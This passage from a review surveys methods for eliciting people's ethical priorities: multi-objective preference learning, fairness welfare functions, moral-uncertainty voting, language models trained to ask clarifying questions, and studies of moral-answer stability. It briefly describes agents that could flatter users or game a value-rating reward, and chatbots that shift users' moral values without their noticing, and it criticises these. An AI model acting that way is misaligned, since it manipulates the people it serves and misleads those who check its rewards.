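The firefighter society had 15 simulated users, three for each of five sets of weights. In the second simulator, a car had to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumps (comfort). This society had 28 users, two for each of 14 sets of weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose these weights so that each set led to a different policy on the Pareto front, the set of Pareto-optimal trade-offs.

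They compared SVSL-P with SVSL, an earlier version that learns only from the fixed collection of answers. They also compared it with the method of Mu and colleagues, after adding a step that sorts users into groups. Each figure below is an average of ten runs. Maximum utility loss is the largest loss in utility for any set of weights when only the groups' learned policies are available, so lower is better.

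| Simulator and method | Groups found | Representativeness | Conciseness | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter, SVSL | 2 | 0.915 | 0.163 | 46.7 |
| Firefighter, Mu and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 0.922 | 0.067 | 1.24 |
| Firefighter, SVSL-P | 4 or 5 | 0.968 | 0.049 | 0.17 |
| Car, SVSL | 1 to 5 | 0.771 | 0.051 | 18.6 |
| Car, Mu and colleagues | 5 to 9 | 0.890 | 0.031 | 1.78 |
| Car, SVSL-P | 4 to 6 | 0.908 | 0.044 | 1.52 |

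SVSL-P represented the users best in both simulators. Its advantage was clear in the firefighter simulator but small in the car simulator, where the difference in utility loss was well within the variation between runs. The groups were fairly similar. In the firefighter society, the two closest groups disagreed on about 5% of pairs, and in some runs two groups with different weights had the same policy. On average, 47% of the groups' policies lay exactly on the true Pareto front, compared with 41% for Mu and colleagues' method.

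The first row shows that representativeness alone is not a sufficient test. SVSL predicted 91.5% of the users' overall preferences correctly, yet the policies trained on its rewards were useless. The ratio that the method minimises didn't reveal the problem either, since it was 0.074 for both SVSL and the far more competent method of Mu and colleagues. A designer has to train policies on the learned rewards and test them before trusting the groups.

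Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say their questions demand less of people than those of Mu and colleagues, which is true of each question but not of the total. Their published settings imply 400 rounds of questions in the firefighter simulator, or 1.32 million pairs. Each of the 15 simulated users judges about 88,000 pairs and gives 264,000 separate answers. At the pace of the small trial by Adikari and colleagues, this would take a person up to 660 hours. The program's memory holds only 10,000 pairs, about three rounds' worth, so it may be possible to ask far less often. The paper lists reducing the number of questions as future work.

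Some weights may stay uncertain no matter how many questions the agent asks. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues study drivers choosing routes through a simulated road network. Correlations between values make the weights harder to learn in this setting. If the fastest route is nearly always the cheapest too, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether they care more about time or money.

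### Training one policy to be fair

When users have to share a policy, the designer can aim directly for a fair compromise. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2026) do this with FPbRL, which learns a reward vector from comparisons and trains the agent to maximise a welfare function, a formula that combines several scores into one measure of how well everyone is doing.

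Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work, used the generalised Gini welfare function. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

welfare = 1 · (lowest score) + ½ · (next lowest) + ¼ · (next) + …

The delivery firm's balanced schedule, (4, 4), gets 4 + 2 = 6. The schedules (10, 0) and (0, 10) each get 0 + 5 = 5, so this rule selects the balanced schedule, which no fixed weights can select.

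FPbRL uses the welfare function both to model the teacher's answers and to train the agent. In the answer model, welfare replaces the ordinary total in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the model predicts that the teacher will favour the clip with higher welfare. During training, the agent estimates its return on each objective, sorts the estimates, and gives the most weight to improving whichever is currently lowest.

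Siddique and colleagues tested the 2023 version on three problems: protecting sea otters and the endangered abalone they eat, collecting three kinds of resource, and controlling traffic lights at a four-way junction. FPbRL achieved higher welfare and more even results than an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent and an agent with a single learned reward. The higher welfare is unsurprising, since only FPbRL was trained to maximise it. At the junction, total waiting time rose slightly because the lights gave more time to roads with fewer cars. The 2026 version adds imperfect simulated teachers, including short-sighted ones and ones whose answers contain errors, and still reports a good balance between efficiency and fairness.

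These experiments don't show that the method can reconcile teachers who disagree. The objectives may stand for different people, such as drivers on four roads, but the answer model assumes a teacher who already judges all of them impartially. A driver who always favours the clip with the shortest wait on one road doesn't fit that model. FPbRL is therefore better suited to learning from a neutral planner than from the drivers themselves.

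The training also doesn't match the teacher's answers, because the teacher applies the welfare function to single trajectories while the agent applies it to its average returns. The agent therefore rates the delivery firm's coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) above (4, 4), with scores of 7.5 and 6, although the teacher would reject either result of the toss.

Like weighted sums, fairness rules that give more weight to the worst-off objective depend on the units. Suppose a rule adds the lower score to half the higher one. Then (5, 5) beats (10, 2) by 7.5 to 7. If the designer records the second objective in units twice as large, the options become (5, 2.5) and (10, 1), and the second option wins by 6 to 5. Before calling any objective the worst off, the designer needs a reason to think that a point on one scale is worth a point on another.

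A single fair policy may also suit some users badly. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) note in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that methods which learn only one don't generalise to users with different preferences, so they train a set of fair policies instead. This again raises the question of who chooses from the set.

### Voting when scales cannot be compared

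Sometimes no common scale exists. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) consider an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct.

The main test is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. A utilitarian theory counts the people harmed, so doing nothing scores −X and diverting scores −1. Under a deontological theory, on which causing harm is wrong, the scores are 0 and −1. If the agent gives the two theories equal credence and adds up the scores weighted by credence, it diverts the trolley when X is above 2. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten doesn't change how that theory ranks the two options, but the agent now diverts only when X is above 11.

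Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not its units. Their first proposal, Nash voting, trains a separate learner for each theory and gives every learner the same budget of votes for each episode. The agent multiplies each learner's votes by its theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total. But the learners vote tactically. In a single trolley problem, each puts all its votes on the action its theory ranks highest, so the theory with the higher credence wins even if the choice matters little under that theory. When the researchers added an option that was second best for both theories, Nash voting almost never chose it.

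Their other proposal, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes from the value estimates:

total vote for a = Σ credence · [Q(s,a) − average Q in state s] / σ

The sum runs over the theories. For each theory, σ measures how much its estimates vary between the actions available in a state, averaged over the states the agent meets. Multiplying a theory's rewards by ten multiplies its σ by ten, so the vote stays the same. Variance voting also chose the compromise option when the two credences were similar.

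If the trolley problem is treated as one decision, with X spread evenly between 1 and 10, σ is about 2.6 for the utilitarian theory and 0.5 for the deontological one. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley when X is above about 6.2, whatever units the theories use. But if X ranged from 1 to 100, the threshold would rise to about 58. The agent would then let 50 people die to avoid harming one, only because its training included larger disasters. Ecoffet and Lehman found a similar flaw when they added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would choose. This action increased the variation in the utilitarian scores, which weakened the utilitarian vote on the actions that mattered.

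No voting rule avoids every such problem. Ecoffet and Lehman cite Arrow's theorem, which proves that no deterministic rule can always respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter decides everything. Their experiments illustrate the flaws well but are small, with simple grids and one training run for each variant. Some of the runs with Nash voting never stabilized.

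The agent in these experiments asks no questions. The designer sets the credences, perhaps from a survey, and they stay fixed unless the designer changes them. The agent trains on many combinations of credences, so it can adopt new ones without retraining. A designer could combine this approach with the groups found by SVSL-P, treating each group's weighted reward as a theory and its share of the population as a credence.

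If each group's budget equals its share of users, and a vote's strength is the square root of what the group spends on it, splitting a group can change the result. Suppose 40% of users oppose an action and 60% support it. The supporters win by 0.77 to 0.63. If the clustering program splits the opponents into two groups of 20%, each group casts 0.45 and together they win by 0.89 to 0.77, although nobody has changed their mind. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards. The problem matters for learned groups because SVSL-P found four groups in some runs and five in others, from the same users.

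### When users mean different things by the same value

SVSL-P depends on users agreeing about what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite medicine as a field where people agree, but their experiments don't test the assumption, because all the simulated users in a society share one true reward vector.

In the energy example, most users might think that equity means equal power for every building, while a minority think it means power according to need. The table shows four plans and a minority user who gives equity a weight of 0.8 and well-being 0.2. The agent has learned the majority's definition of equity.

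| Plan | Equity as equal shares | Equity as need | Well-being | User's own score | Agent's score, equity weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

The user prefers A to B. Under the majority's meaning of equity, only an equity weight below about 0.14 can explain this answer, so the agent infers that a user who cares mostly about equity hardly cares about it. The agent then also makes mistakes on choices where the two meanings agree. Plan C is fairer than plan D under both meanings, and the user strongly prefers it, but the agent picks D. Adding more groups wouldn't help, because every group in SVSL-P uses the same reward vector.

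A reward model trained on pooled answers has the same weakness, and the designer is even less likely to notice it because nobody answers questions about individual values. FPbRL would fit one reward vector to a mixture of meanings and might then protect an objective that no user recognises. LEMUR works better here because each teacher has a separate model, but it can't use one teacher's answers to learn about another. Under variance voting, the designer can enter the two meanings as separate theories if somebody notices the difference and writes a reward function for each.

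Coherence can't distinguish disagreement among users from poor learning, because both lower it. Suppose 40% of users hold the minority view and the two meanings conflict on 30% of pairs. A program that learned the majority's meaning perfectly would have a coherence of 0.88. In the car simulator, SVSL-P reached a coherence of only 0.75 for comfort, even though every user meant the same thing by it.

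The designer can test this more directly by comparing the users' answers before training any model. The designer can show several users the same pairs of trajectories, ask which one in each pair better serves a named value, and repeat some of the questions to the same user later. If users contradict each other much more often than they contradict themselves, they probably mean different things by that value. The designer can then split it in two, for example dividing fairness into equal shares and need, and let users weigh each one separately.

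## Training language models to ask about values

MORAL and QSOM-MORL choose each question from options that a program can list, such as pairs of trajectories or actions on a menu. An agent built on a language model can ask anything it can put into a sentence, so it has more to decide. If a user of the energy system writes "keep the flat comfortable, but don't be wasteful", the agent has to choose a topic to ask about, such as the cost or the neighbours' share of the power, and word the question without pushing the user towards an answer. It then has to work out what a reply like "depends whether my mother is staying" means for the heating, and decide when to stop asking and act.

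The formulas for comparisons don't cover this, because a program can't score every possible sentence and the Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to the reply about the mother. Researchers instead treat each word or part of a word as an action and use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write questions that earn a high reward. Their systems differ mainly in how they calculate that reward.

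### Rewarding questions that could change a verdict

The closest attempt on moral questions is an early one. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, started from Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. Delphi labels a short description of an action as bad, ok or good. Offering someone a cup of coffee is normally fine, but offering it to a toddler is not, and ClarifyDelphi learns to ask the question that would reveal the difference. Each round of training works as follows:

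1. A question model reads a situation and writes a question. It has already learned from about 33,000 questions written by crowdworkers.
2. An answer model imagines two replies, one that supports the usual judgement and one that undermines it. A filter removes replies that contradict the situation or add nothing to it.
3. Another model merges the situation, the question and each reply into a sentence, such as "offering a cup of coffee to a toddler".
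4. Delphi gives each sentence a probability of being bad, ok and good.
5. The question model receives a larger reward the further apart these two sets of probabilities are.

The reward is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

reward = H(½P₁ + ½P₂) − ½H(P₁) − ½H(P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are Delphi's probabilities after the two replies, and H is entropy, as in the formula for information gain. The reward, in bits, ranges from 0 if P₁ and P₂ are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The probabilities in the table are invented.

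| Question | Imagined replies | Probabilities of bad, ok and good | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | A toddler; a colleague | (0.8, 0.2, 0); (0, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.80 |
| When did you offer it? | Late at night; in the morning | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6); (0, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.07 |

This is the information the reply would give about the verdict if both replies were equally likely. If only one coffee in a hundred went to a toddler, asking "who" would give 0.06 bits on average, slightly less than asking "when", but its reward would still be 0.80. Ignoring how likely each reply is makes sense when the rare reply would reveal a serious harm, but it also means a far-fetched question can earn as much reward as a sensible one.

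Pyatkin and colleagues tested the questions on 500 situations. Crowdworkers judged each situation, then said whether they could think of an answer that would reverse their judgement and one that would reinforce it. The last column shows how often the imagined answers changed Delphi's judgement.

| Method | Could reverse | Could reinforce | Both | Delphi's verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 25% |
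| Always ask a "why" question | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Write 14 questions, keep the one with the highest reward | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 33% |
| Question model before reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 21% |

People found ClarifyDelphi's questions the most useful, but picking the highest-reward question from 14 changed Delphi's verdict most often. Judging the methods by reward alone would therefore have favored one that people found less useful. Pyatkin and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that Delphi's probabilities aren't always well calibrated.

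ClarifyDelphi asks about facts, not about the user's values. Delphi applies the same standards to everyone, largely drawn from crowdworkers in the United States, so a user who puts honesty above kindness has no way to tell it. ClarifyDelphi also doesn't learn when to stop asking. Its designers limit each conversation to three turns because the merged sentences deteriorate after that.

Later researchers replaced the two imagined replies with whole conversations. In these, the simulated user has information the agent needs, and the agent earns reward for what it achieves with the answers. Most of this work is not about morality.

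### Filling the gaps in a profile

An agent can also learn to ask without a reward. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) began with written profiles of people's taste in films. A language model sorted the items in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question for each one. The researchers then deleted the items one at a time, starting with the most specific, and trained a second model to read the remaining items and ask the question that would recover the one just deleted.

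The trained model started with an empty profile and asked a simulated user up to ten questions. The rebuilt profiles scored 0.68 against the originals on ROUGE, a measure of text overlap, up from 0.40 before training. The model asked about genre and era first, then directors, then details such as special effects. The simulated user also needed training, because a larger but untrained one more often failed to find answers in the profile.

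Asking broad questions first would also suit values, since a user who doesn't care about ecology needn't answer detailed questions about it. But this training treats every item in the profile as worth asking about, even if it is irrelevant to the decision the agent faces.

### Rewarding a whole conversation

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments in which a language model mostly has to talk to a simulated user. The tasks include booking travel that fits preferences the user hasn't stated, guessing what the user is thinking of, and finding the hidden twist in a story. The model earns points under fixed rules as the conversation progresses, and another language model writes the user's replies. None of the tasks involves an ethical trade-off. In one task, the model earns points by changing the user's attitude, which an agent that asks about values should not learn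 to do.

In the guessing game, "Is it alive?" earns no points, although the correct guess may depend on the answer. When Qian and colleagues gave each turn only its own points, training collapsed. Their best design scores the conversation as a whole:

score = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the number of points earned on turn 1, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a conversation that earns its only point on turn 2 scores 0.9, and one that earns it on turn 6 scores 0.59. The agent attempts each task eight times. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each score with the average of the eight and makes everything the agent did in the better attempts more likely. This includes any useless questions it asked, but those should appear in good and bad attempts alike, so their credit tends to cancel out.

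The table shows average results for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Score for the conversation | Credit for each turn | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, as above | Same for every turn | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Discounted | Own points, rescaled to lie between 0.5 and 1 | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Discounted | Discounted points from that turn onwards | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Plain sum | Same for every turn | 0.466 | 0.508 |

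The smaller model scored 0.293 before training, and GPT-4o scored 0.445. Nearly half the test items are travel bookings, so the average depends heavily on them. GPT-4o remained much better at the guessing game, scoring 0.85 against 0.56 for the best 8-billion-parameter model. Before reinforcement learning, the models were trained on example conversations, and without this step they stopped improving early.

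Qwen3-32B, a fairly cheap open model, simulated the user during training, and the stronger GPT-4o did so in the tests. The agents kept their gains after the switch, so they had not just adapted to one simulator. Agents trained with GPT-4o generally did even better, probably because the same model simulated the user in training and in the tests. However, both simulators follow the same rules about what the user knows and wants, so the switch mainly tests whether the agent can handle different phrasing.

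### Asking under a limit

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, work on image generation, where they can measure exactly what the agent has found out. They take a detailed description of a photograph, hide between 1 and 15 details, and have a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. The simulated user is a language model that knows the full description but has instructions to reveal only what the agent asks about. After the conversation, the agent writes a description for an image generator, and its reward is the share of hidden details that this description contains:

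recovered share = Σ wᵢ · χᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Both sums run over the hidden details. χᵢ is 1 if the description includes detail i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the importance of that detail. Training used equal weights.

This reward approximates the total value of information. Suppose the agent could recover 15% of the details without asking, 25% after one question, still 25% after two, and 60% after three. The gains are 10, 0 and 35 percentage points, which add up to 45, the final share minus the starting share. Rewarding the final share therefore gives the agent an incentive to ask a question that reveals nothing itself but leads to a better one.

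The program assigns credit by running 32 conversations about the same request and subtracting their average reward from each conversation's reward. If the average is 0.5 and one conversation earns 0.7, everything the agent wrote in that conversation gets a credit of 0.2. The subtraction removes most of the credit for details the agent can guess, because the agent will guess them in most of the 32 conversations.

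With a patient simulated user and one question per hidden detail, training raised the recovered share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the agent couldn't ask questions, the share was 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from its questions, not from better guesses.

The researchers also simulated an impatient user, who stops after p answers:

Pr(p ≤ b) = (b / B)^1.5

When the agent may ask at most B = 10 questions, the impatient user gives five or fewer answers in about 35% of conversations. The researchers had expected that training with this user might teach the agent to ask the most valuable questions first. But in tests with impatient users, the agent trained on impatient users recovered 65.9%, compared with 69.1% for the one trained on patient users. The equal weights may partly explain this, since they gave the agent no reward for asking about important details before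 minor ones.

When the trained agents could decide when to stop asking, they usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. They had never practised stopping, because the training program fixed the number of questions. Their questions were also 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's. An agent with a limited number of questions has a reason to combine several into one, so a designer who wants to spare the user effort should also deduct reward for length.

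### Rewarding a single question

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure the effect of each reply directly. Their agent, CIGAsk, answers questions about financial tables and other texts. Some of these are ambiguous, such as a request for a figure that doesn't say which year. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it:

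gain = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply)

The gain is 1.1 if the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, and 0 if the probability doesn't change. The copy stays fixed so that the measure doesn't drift as the agent learns.

An agent that never asks gets no signal from this formula, so CIGAsk also gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. On its main test, the 7-billion-parameter version asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Only 16% of requests in that dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates about six in ten of its clarifying questions would be about clear requests.

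Other systems assign credit to individual questions more precisely. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that writes several questions at the same point in a conversation. A simulated user answers each one, and the program rewards the agent according to how much it learned. Because the preceding conversation is identical, comparing these rewards isolates a question's effect better than comparing whole conversations does. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the reward for a question adds what it reveals immediately to an estimate of what it makes possible later. A cap on the immediate part keeps one lucky question from dominating training.

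### Choosing which value to ask about

These rewards leave the choice of topic to the language model. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* makes that choice explicit by selecting a pair of replies and an objective together, as described earlier. Its score for objective k is

score = |q − pₖ| · novelty

Here q is the agent's current probability that the first reply is better, and pₖ is its estimated probability that an answer about objective k would favour that reply. Novelty falls as the agent asks more similar questions about the same objective. Suppose q is 0.6, and pₖ is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The differences from q are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent asks about harmlessness if both questions are equally novel.

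Pairs on which objectives conflict tend to score well, because the agent can't match both. If the objectives' estimates are 0.9 and 0.2, q must differ from at least one of them by 0.35 or more. Some earlier methods discard such pairs as noise, but discarding them here lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

The full method also had the highest average reward in all nine, with every method limited to 1,800 answers. For one model, it scored 10.72 on helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 9.37 for random selection. For the same model on a dataset with five objectives, its lead was only 69.55 to 69.46, which is within the variation between evaluation runs. Reward models supplied the answers, so these results are weak evidence of how people would respond.

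The score has a serious problem for ethical questions because it is zero when q and pₖ are both 0.5, even though the agent has no idea what the answer will be. Either answer would change the agent, but the two expected changes cancel out. If a designer applied the score to a user's overall preference, the agent would not ask when it was most uncertain. Information gain doesn't have this problem. The method also trains the agent with equal weights on all objectives, so it learns which reply is more harmless but not how much harmlessness matters to a particular user.

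### What an ethical version needs

None of these systems learns a user's ethical priorities by asking about them.

| Work | What the agent asks about | Ethical trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues | Facts that could change a moral verdict | Moral questions, but the same standards for every user |
| Montazeralghaem and colleagues | Taste in films | None |
| Qian and colleagues | Travel, puzzles and other tasks | None |
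| Pranav M R and colleagues | Details of an image | None |
| Li, Wu and Meng | Missing details in factual questions | None |
| *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* | Which reply is better on one objective | Objectives conflict, but all have equal weight |

To use this method to train a model to ask about values, a designer first has to give the simulated user hidden values instead of hidden travel plans or image details. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used suitable profiles in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. The profiles came from 959 people in the United States who had filled in a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, such as security, achievement and concern for others. Consent terms prevent them from releasing the profiles, but a designer could collect new ones with the same questionnaire.

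Their system is given the user's profile and asks nothing, but one result suggests what an agent that does ask should find out. They multiplied each value's importance to the user by its relevance to the request, then gave the model the two highest-scoring values, along with relevant values the user cared little about. The values in its advice then correlated with the user's ranking at 0.37, compared with 0.29 when the model was given the whole profile and 0.13 when it was given none of it. An agent can judge relevance from the request, so it only needs to ask how important the few relevant values are, instead of giving the user the whole questionnaire.

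The requests must also contain conflicts that they don't settle. Poole and Jahanbakhsh wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict and favoring either one is defensible. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages to a chatbot, they found such conflicts in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

The energy example shows how to check whether a conflict is worth asking about. Suppose half the simulated users have weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so they score a3 at 3.7 and a1 at 3.3. The other half give well-being a weight of 0.1 and the remaining values 0.3 each, so they score a3 at 3.05 and a1 at 3.45. If the request could come from either group, an agent that doesn't ask averages 3.375 whichever action it picks. An agent that asks and learns the user's group averages 3.575, a gain of 0.2 before any penalty for asking.

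The same calculation gives a reward equal to the score of the chosen action under the hidden weights, minus the penalties for asking. Flattery can't raise this reward, but if the reward were the user's approval, the agent could earn more by being agreeable, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Scoring the text of the advice is safer, but an agent could still exploit it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh have a language model rate how strongly a text expresses each value, and an agent trained on those ratings could learn to mention the user's favourite values while recommending something else. The ratings also correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.48).

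The designer should fix the hidden weights before the conversation starts, because questions can change what people say they value. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral ratings through questions and comparisons, without judging them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people shifted temporarily towards personal concerns after discussing a dilemma with a chatbot instructed not to advocate any value.

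Language models also favour some values over others. In *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026), simulated users and assistants argued for opposite sides of a value conflict over ten turns. All three assistant models favoured independence over security and concern for others over power, and the side that matched these preferences usually won. If most of the simulated users in training share the model's preferences, the agent can do well by guessing and never learn to ask. Training should therefore present each conflict equally often with users on either side.

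## Checking the result with real people

A good score against a simulated user's hidden values is weak evidence that the agent will learn a real person's values well. People may answer the same question differently a week later, or combine values in a way that the agent's model of their answers doesn't allow.

### How steady people's moral answers are

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants saw five facts about each patient, such as the years of life the transplant would add. They answered 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order.

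The analysis covers the 52 participants who answered at least 300 questions. On three easy comparisons, they gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On three comparisons that divided the group, they gave it 86 to 88% of the time. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the changes, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one comparison). They changed most often when the weights fitted to their answers gave the two patients similar scores, which is roughly what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

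Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether the weights themselves changed. They fitted a model to each session's answers and counted how often two models of the same person agreed across all possible comparisons. Because 60 answers are too few to fit a model precisely, they ran the same analysis on a simulated user that followed a fixed list of priorities without error.

| Source of the two models | Agreement |
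|---|---|
| Simulated user, two sessions | 89.3% |
| One person, two sessions | 82.7% |
| Two different people, all sessions | 77.7% |

A person's sessions disagreed by 17.3 points. About 10.7 points of disagreement appear even for a simulated user whose views never change, so the remaining 6.6 are a better estimate of real inconsistency than the full 17.3.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), supports these findings. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6 to 20% of the time, most often when the facts favoured different options. A model of the individual made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures. In three of four tests, predictions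 for the unstable group also got worse as more questions passed.

The stable participants changed too, relying more and more on the fact they already considered most important. Keswani and colleagues can't tell whether these people were tired or had settled on a view. A designer would want the agent to learn from a settled view but ignore the effects of tiredness. Repeated sessions are also hard to run, since only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five.

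Interviews show why a weighted sum may be a poor model of people's moral choices. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the public to explain their choices about kidney allocation. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six said they were unsure of some of their judgements.

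Some priorities can't appear in a single comparison. For example, a user of the energy system might want no household to go cold more often than its neighbours. To choose which of two households should go cold tonight, this user would need to know what happened on other nights. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that such comparisons can't reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, however many the agent asks for.

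Flanigan and Si also simulated people torn between priorities. When these people had to choose and did so in a biased or random way, the agent's accuracy fell a lot on some measures and a little on others. When they could report indecision, the agent needed considerably fewer questions. This is consistent with Drago and colleagues' argument that refusals to choose are informative, and designers can offer "undecided" as an answer with very little effort.

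When a chatbot's questions change people's values, the change can last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes an experiment with 53 people in which the shifts in moral ratings grew from standardised effects of 0.74 to 1.58 immediately after the conversations to 1.04 to 2.07 two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot caused no change, and participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. A person who gives an agent the same answer two weeks apart may therefore be repeating a view they got from the agent.

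### When chosen questions do worse than random ones

Inconsistent answers can do more damage when the agent uses them to choose its next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this on simulated users with faults that psychologists have found in people. Most of the users scored options by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. The agent asked for 5 to 50 comparisons, fitted its own weighted sum to the answers, and predicted the user's answers on 1,000 new comparisons. Each result is an average over 50 users.

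The agent either asked about random pairs or drew 1,000 candidate pairs and chose one. It chose either the pair for which the user's preference was hardest to predict from its current weights, or the pair with the highest information gain, the measure favoured by Bıyık and colleagues. When users answered consistently and used a weighted sum, both selection methods beat random questions in every case. The table shows the results for other users.

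| Simulated user | Chosen questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| 5 features; keeps only its top priority after 10 questions | Information gain pulled ahead within 10 more questions |
| 5 features; switches to unrelated priorities | Information gain pulled ahead within 20 more questions |
| 10 features; keeps only its top priority after 20 or 30 questions | No better, and sometimes worse, up to the 50th question |
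| Follows if-then rules instead of weights | No better with few features, slightly better with many |
| Relies on features the agent can't see | The advantage shrank as more features were missing |
| Makes random errors after scoring the options | Information gain still did better, even with large errors |
| Draws slightly different weights for every question | Almost no advantage |

When the user's priorities change late, the agent already has many outdated answers and keeps choosing pairs that would refine an estimate based on them. Random questions don't depend on that estimate.

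The last two rows look alike but have different effects, as the choice between a1 and a3 shows. With weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, a3 leads by 0.4. Suppose each weight varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lead then has a standard deviation of about 0.49, and the user picks a3 79% of the time. If the agent finds a pair with differences twice as large, both the lead and its standard deviation double, so the user still picks the better option 79% of the time. If the same variation came from errors made after scoring, the standard deviation would stay at 0.49 for the new pair, and the user would pick the better option 95% of the time. Choosing clearer pairs therefore gives the agent more reliable answers only if the user's weights don't change between questions.

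The kind of instability therefore matters as well as the amount. The stable participants in the 2025 kidney study drifted towards their main priority, and the simulations suggest an agent can often cope with this drift if there are few features. The 153 unstable participants changed their weights substantially between sessions, which is closer to the cases where choosing questions didn't help. The 2024 comparison didn't include real people, so a designer should test chosen questions against random ones on people before relying on the chosen ones.

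### Whether people want to be asked

To find out whether people want an agent to consult them, Chaput ran a questionnaire on QSOM-MORL, which asks the user whenever no action meets the user's thresholds. Participants read about the energy system, set their thresholds, and then said whether they agreed with how the system had classified each of four situations.

In 75 responses, people wanted the situation treated as a dilemma so that they could decide. In 17, they would have preferred the system to handle it. One person wanted to choose because they didn't trust the system's ethical judgement, while another didn't want to because they had other things to do. Respondents struggled to set thresholds and had to read a lot of explanation before they could start.

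These figures count responses, and each person judged four situations, so the 92 responses could come from as few as 23 people. Judging four imaginary situations also takes little effort. In the earlier test of QSOM-MORL, the user faced 10,000 dilemmas and had to define 42 contexts. Some of the people who wanted to decide everything might have changed their minds well before finishing that much work.

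An average penalty for asking hides this disagreement. In the example from the section on language models, asking which of two groups a user belongs to raised the expected score by 0.2. Suppose four users in five would accept a penalty of 0.05 for the interruption, and the fifth would set the penalty at 1. The average is 0.24, which is more than the gain from asking, so an agent trained on the average never asks, although most users would welcome the question. The designer could instead let each user set how often the agent may ask, with an option to leave everything to the agent, as Chaput recommends.

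Some respondents wanted to decide for themselves. If people value having a say even when the agent would have chosen the same action, the value-of-information formulas will make the agent ask too rarely.

### Advice from a program and from a person

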